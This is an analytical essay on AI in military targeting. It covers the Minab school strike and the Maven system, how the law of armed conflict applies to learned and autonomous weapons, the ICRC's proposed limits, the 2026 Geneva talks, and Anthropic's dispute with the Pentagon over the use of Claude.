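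In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon has not released the findings.

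Death tolls differ as well. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Another UN communication, in July, cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths in March, and The New Arab later cited a state media figure of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. Some of the difference may be due to difficulty identifying bodies, but the explanation of how the school became a target does not depend on the death toll.

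### People, institutions or software

Palantir declined to comment for the Post's report on the strike. Some former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site had probably been on a target list long before anyone used Maven for Iran.

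Human judgement alone is not a safe standard to return to, because serious targeting errors do not require a learned system. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because intelligence databases still listed the embassy's old address. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

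Some headlines have claimed more than the evidence supports, such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The article itself reports that the unreleased review also named outdated intelligence and reduced civilian-harm staffing. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven at its start, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake".

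The software may have made a difference even if a person made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the call at Minab, and he is probably right, since US procedure requires it. But a program that shortens list-making from hours to minutes can make careless approvals more likely if its users trust it too much. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

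Nobody has publicly shown that a learned model failed at Minab. A model would have failed if, for example, a detector had examined recent images of the school and labelled it a barracks. The known facts point to a wrong entry in a database, which a program with no learned parts would also have passed on. The full investigation could change this conclusion, because it may explain how Maven ranked the site and what data it used.

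The database error resembles concept shift, since the correct label for a set of coordinates changed but the stored label did not. A detector working from current images might have caught the error, because a walled yard with a playground and sports markings looks different from a naval building. Maven's weakness at Minab may have been that nobody used image recognition where it could have helped.

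Image recognition has a worse documented record overall. Detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain is a failure to generalise. But neither the Somalia study nor the accounts of Barisha and the Iraq strikes trace a civilian death to a detector's wrong label. This is weak evidence that there were no such deaths, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the detectors and has left reviews unpublished.

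### Using AI to check the intelligence

After the strike, Central Command made dozens of updates to the decision-support system with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. In comments to the Los Angeles Times, some targeting experts had proposed a similar measure, an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps.

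This could prevent many errors, if people act on the results. Suppose the new check catches 90% of the 20 outdated entries in the earlier list of 1,000 targets and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980. It will flag 18 outdated entries and 98 correct ones, so analysts will have to examine 116 sites closely instead of 1,000. But more than four in five of the flags will be false alarms, and an analyst under pressure may start to dismiss them. Before Minab, officials already had a system that prompted them to recheck old intelligence, and they ignored the warnings.

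Opponents can also adapt to the check. If playgrounds and sports markings lead Maven to treat a building as civilian, an army could paint a football pitch beside a command post. Analysts would have to investigate such a site without assuming it is either a school or a disguise. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already alleged in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools, and a commander who believes this may give less weight to signs of civilian use.

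Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database by itself. This restriction is sensible, since a wrong automatic correction could spread to every program that reads the database. But it means a person has to enter each correction, and in 2019 the same kind of gap kept the analyst's note from reaching the people who chose the targets.

The military will also need records of civilian harm to find out whether the new checks work. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database while cutting civilian-protection staff, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Lewis thinks checking the results matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to one software release because it had logged what its cars did at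 each bus. To do the same for Maven, the Pentagon would have to record which tools contributed to each strike, what they recommended and who or what was really at the site.

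## The law of armed conflict and learned weapons

The people who planned the Minab strike had duties under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, whatever software they used. Its main modern text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977 for wars between states. The United States and Iran have signed the Protocol but not ratified it. Most of its core rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds every country and covers civil wars too.

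The rules apply to people, such as "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57. The legal question is therefore whether someone who uses a learned system can still meet these duties, which depends on how much that person leaves to the system. With a decision-support system such as Maven, a person formally approves each target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. A landmine fits this definition although it does not use a learned system, but the hardest cases are weapons that are both autonomous and learned.

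The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC concludes that, when activating the weapon, the user must assess the legality of every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC asks users to account only for changes they could reasonably foresee, and not every honest mistake is punishable under the law. Without these limits, the standard would be very high. If each of 50 strikes had an independent 99% chance of being lawful, the chance that all of them were lawful would be only about 61%.

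### Distinction and doubt

The rule of distinction permits attacks only against combatants and military objectives (Article 48). Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

Distinguishing military objectives from civilian objects depends partly on perception. A weapon has to find a tank and tell it from a tractor. A learned detector may do this well in conditions like those it was trained in but badly in unfamiliar ones, such as snow. A tank is a military objective by nature, so recognising it mostly settles whether it may be attacked. A civilian truck is a military objective only while it serves a military use, such as carrying soldiers to the front. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to target such trucks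 could strike similar ones full of fleeing civilians. Since the trucks look the same, someone has to find out who is inside and judge whether destroying one would still bring a military advantage.

When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat the person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for homes, schools and places of worship. Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the attacker has assessed the available information. In the Galić case of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable to believe, on the information the attacker had, that the target was a combatant.

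A weapon could apply a rule about doubt by holding fire when its detector's score is below a threshold. Someone would have to choose that threshold, and detections scored 0.9 would have to be correct nine times in ten where the weapon is used, not just where its developers tested it.

### A person with a rifle

Suppose a drone films a person walking along a track with a rifle. A good detector can find the rifle, but several different kinds of people could be carrying it.

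| Person with the rifle | Lawful target? | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A fighter on the way to an attack | Yes | Whether the person belongs to an armed force or is joining the fighting |
| A guard protecting a grain store from thieves | No | Who employs the guard, and against whom |
| A farmer who carries a rifle because of bandits | No | Local habits, and what the farmer was doing earlier |
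| A fighter who is surrendering | No | What the person's gestures mean in that situation |

The guard's legal status can change without any change in the picture. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so (Article 51), and defending an ammunition depot against enemy troops would normally count as direct participation. In a similar example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps this protection if the aim is to sell them, but loses it if the aim is to help the enemy.

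A system can use other cues, such as clothing, companions and direction of travel. Suppose it flags 90% of armed fighters and wrongly flags 10% of other armed people. In a valley that most civilians have left, 80% of the people with rifles are fighters, and so are about 97% of those the system flags. In the next valley, where farmers have stayed, only 20% of the people with rifles are fighters. Only 69% of those flagged there are fighters, so nearly one flag in three marks a person whom nobody may lawfully attack. This is label shift, because the proportion of fighters changes while the cues work equally well in both valleys. A threshold that is defensible in the first valley may therefore be unlawful in the second. A commander who knows the local mix can correct for it, but reliable figures on who carries rifles in a war zone are rarely available.

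Surrender is harder still, because a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is defenceless because of wounds, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. States have not agreed on a signal for surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle can also look to a sensor much like one about to raise it.

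The ICRC adds that using weapons unable to recognise surrender could, particularly at scale, amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which Article 40 forbids. Armies lawfully use artillery shells, which cannot recognise surrender either, so this inability alone does not make a weapon unlawful. The argument is most convincing for a swarm that seeks out individual people, because the swarm would keep finding those who had stopped fighting.

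Despite these problems, a machine would not necessarily do worse than a soldier, who might see only a silhouette with a rifle and have a second to decide. A drone could watch the same person for six hours and record that they spent the morning mending a fence. It can also wait, because it has no life to protect. Longer observation helps with the farmer and perhaps with the guard, but less with the surrendering fighter, because the fighter's earlier behaviour was consistent with being a lawful target.

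### Proportionality and precautions

An attack on a lawful target can still be illegal. Article 51 forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker has to perceive, or at least estimate, who is nearby and what the explosion will do to them. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, such as a hospital losing power. The attacker then has to judge the value of the target and whether the harm is excessive.

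Software can help estimate civilian deaths from a strike. If there is a 30% chance that a family of five is at home and the blast would kill them all, the expected toll is 1.5 deaths. A model trained on records of daily life might estimate the chance that they are home better than a tired analyst, at least until the war changes where people sleep and when they go out.

A model cannot learn the second half of the judgement from measured answers, because none exist. A bridge may be very valuable an hour before an enemy column reaches it and worth little the next day, depending on plans and events that the weapon's cameras cannot detect. The law also gives no formula for weighing a bridge against lives. A model trained on past commanders' decisions would learn what those commanders accepted, including their mistakes. A commander can instead make the judgement in advance for a narrow class of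 attacks, such as strikes on radars in empty desert, so that the weapon only has to stay within that class.

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

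Verification and cancellation depend mostly on current information, so a learned system may improve both. A seeker that recognises a child in the last five seconds of flight could steer a missile into an empty field, which an ordinary shell cannot do. But deciding which precautions are feasible takes judgement. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot skip a precaution just because an autonomous weapon acts too fast to allow it. If another available weapon would have allowed a warning or a last check by a person, the law may require the attacker to use that one.

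### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This review resembles the approval of a driverless car, except that the country reviews its own weapon and need not publish the result. The reviewer must consider the normal or expected circumstances of use. One ground for rejection is that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires.

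The reviewer of a learned weapon needs to know both how often it fails and how it will behave in particular circumstances. Trials measure the failure rate, but only for conditions like those of the trials. If a weapon completes 3,000 trial engagements without choosing a wrong target, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its error rate in such conditions is below one in 1,000. But if 10% of its wartime engagements involve weather, vehicles or decoys that the trials left out, and it chooses wrongly in a fifth of those, its overall error rate is at least 2%, or 20 times the upper limit from the trials.

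The reviewer could approve the weapon only for the tested conditions, much as a regulator approves an operational design domain (ODD). But an army that recovers an unexploded munition may be able to practise against a copy of its network, as KataGo's adversary did. Good trials therefore include a team that tries to fool the weapon, although even a skilled team will not find every way to do so.

A weapon that continues to learn in the field soon differs from the version that was reviewed. If each update had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one serious fault after 100 updates would be 63%. The ICRC maintains that a change in how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review. This requirement is sound, but slow reviews could leave soldiers with software that the enemy has already learned to deceive. A compromise is to update the weapon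 only between missions and repeat a large set of tests with each update.

The ICRC is less careful when it lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable. Its main argument concerns systems whose functioning changes after activation. Most learned systems can be frozen before use, and a frozen network doesn't change during an attack. It can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, but that risk depends on how far the conditions of use differ from the trial conditions.

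### Context and opacity

The legal scholar Joshua Hughes, in a chapter written around 2019, argues that algorithms produced by deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) cannot understand context and that people can hardly ever follow their reasoning. The algorithms may therefore appear to work when they do not. Hughes concludes that they could comply with the rules on targeting only in "very narrow circumstances", and that fully autonomous weapons should not rely on them to recognise targets unless developers can make them explainable and able to understand context.

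The pneumonia detectors that learned to recognise the hospital support the point about false appearances. The claim about context holds up less well now. Hughes wrote before models could work out the rules of unfamiliar games or tidy bedrooms they had never seen, and a current model could describe much of what makes the person on the track ambiguous. But it often could not resolve the ambiguity, because the guard's employer and the thief's intentions are often missing from the data, and a better network cannot recover them. Hughes's narrow circumstances therefore remain a reasonable limit, mainly because the necessary evidence is often missing outside them.

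*Algorithmic fog of war* argues that AI whose workings cannot be interpreted at all is inconsistent with states' legal obligations. Armies want automation because it is fast and keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link. These advantages matter most in complicated, hostile places, where programmers cannot write adequate rules, so developers turn to learned models whose workings are hard to interpret. The law, however, depends on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do and explain afterwards what it did.

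Defenders of opaque models can reply that commanders cannot inspect a soldier's brain either, and that tests can establish a model's error rate as long as use resembles testing. When use differs, knowing how the model works becomes valuable. A reviewer who knows that a detector relies on the contrast between a vehicle and dark ground can predict that it will be less reliable in snow. The objection to opaque models is therefore strongest in open environments, where armies have most reason to choose such models. It is weak for a narrow task with thorough tests, and few systems are completely opaque, because engineers can at least alter an image and see how the output changes.

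### Soldiers as the standard

Supporters of autonomous weapons often reply that the fair comparison is with real soldiers. Soldiers panic, take revenge and misjudge what they see, and a weapon that feels neither fear nor anger might break the law less often. Waymo's crash record shows that a largely learned system can outperform average human drivers in an open environment, so this argument could be right in principle.

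Comparable evidence is missing for weapons. To compare a weapon with soldiers, researchers would need to know how many attacks each made in similar conditions and have reliable findings about who died. Armies rarely publish either. The comparison also depends on which soldiers are chosen, much as the "careful and competent" driver sets a higher standard than the average one. A low average error rate cannot excuse a particular attack, because the rule of distinction applies to each attack separately.

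Even a weapon that errs less often than soldiers can kill more civilians if it makes attacks easier. Suppose soldiers choose the wrong target in 10 of 100 attacks. An autonomous weapon that errs only 5% of the time but makes 300 attacks possible would choose the wrong target in 15. Copies of the weapon would also share faults and fixes, as Waymo's cars do, whereas soldiers differ, and one may refuse an order that the others would carry out.

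Some autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and existing law recognises this. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area but, according to the ICRC, exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten such bombs if each bomb can detect and attack a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself. The treaty treats automatic target detection as part of a safeguard. By the same reasoning, if an army could attack a tank with either 40 unguided shells or one seeker that reliably recognises tanks, the duty to minimise civilian harm might favour the seeker.

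Landmines have had the opposite effect. They too attack without further human input, but almost anything that steps on one can set it off, and they stay active for years. Most countries accepted a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, after earlier restrictions had proved inadequate. Whether an autonomous weapon reduces harm depends on how well it recognises its targets, how long it remains active and what it replaces. A seeker may save lives if it is used instead of a barrage, but not if there would otherwise have been no attack.

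### Limits on target, place and time

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. It would also limit the area, duration and number of attacks. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

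These limits resemble the ODD of a driverless car, and a rough formula shows why they work:

expected wrongful strikes = civilian objects per km² per hour × area × hours × chance of a wrongful strike on each

Suppose two civilian trucks per square kilometre pass each hour, and the weapon mistakes 1% of them for military ones. Over 10 square kilometres and five hours, it would wrongly strike one truck on average. Over one square kilometre and half an hour, it would wrongly strike 0.01 on average, a hundredfold reduction without any improvement in the network. Tight limits also make the 1% easier to trust, because the user can check that conditions in a small area over a short period resemble those of the tests.

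Naval missile defence is the standard example of such a bounded setting. The Phalanx gun on many warships uses radar to track fast incoming objects and can fire without an order. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so a crew has little time to approve each shot. An incoming missile is a military objective by nature, and its speed and path distinguish it from nearly everything else. The gun covers a small area, the crew can switch it off, and few civilians are usually near a warship under attack at sea. The commander can therefore make almost all the legal judgements before turning the gun on.

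Phalanx has still made mistakes. In 1991 a Phalanx on one American ship fired at decoys released by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the *Missouri*. In 1996, during an exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Phalanx also worked for decades without a learned model, which suggests that hand-written rules are often good enough in the conditions where an autonomous weapon is easiest to justify. Learning adds most where targets are varied and the background is cluttered, but the ICRC's limits would exclude autonomous weapons from many of those places.

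The main military objection to the proposal is that wars are often fought in cities, where an army would have to use other weapons, some of which might do more harm. An enemy could also keep civilians near its tanks to protect them from autonomous attack, though the law forbids this. If tests showed that a particular seeker harmed fewer civilians in towns than the available alternatives, a complete ban on its use there would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds, but no such evidence exists yet. Until it does, the limits keep such weapons where their users can best predict what they will do. The limits also largely match current practice, since the ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons operate only where civilians are absent and that a person supervises almost all of them.

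### Geneva in November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a new treaty. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But decisions required consensus, so any one country could block them.

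*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night the "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status undecided.

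Løvold, who works for Lex International, is openly disappointed with the result. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes it to American and Russian opposition. The decision keeps the talks going, but either country can still block binding rules. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines. This would be faster but would not bind countries that refused to join, which might include those with the most advanced weapons. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

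### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive permits such weapons, but designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so human judgment can be limited to deciding when and where to activate a weapon. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks are exempt from this approval.

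Several of the Pentagon's requirements address the problems of generalisation. Tests must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must go through testing again. These requirements are sensible, but the Pentagon itself decides whether a weapon has met them.

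In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether the company that built a model or the armed forces that would use it should decide when it is ready.

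The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. These rulings concern security and free speech and do not establish how often Claude would choose a wrong target.

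In household tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude models controlling a simulated robot often misunderstood their surroundings. This gives Amodei's argument some support, since a weapon that used such a model to pick out people in a street could fail in the same way. The tests are much weaker evidence about a purpose-built seeker over open water, where a few measurements identify the target. Amodei's claim is about fully autonomous weapons in general, but reliability has to be shown for a particular weapon, target and place.
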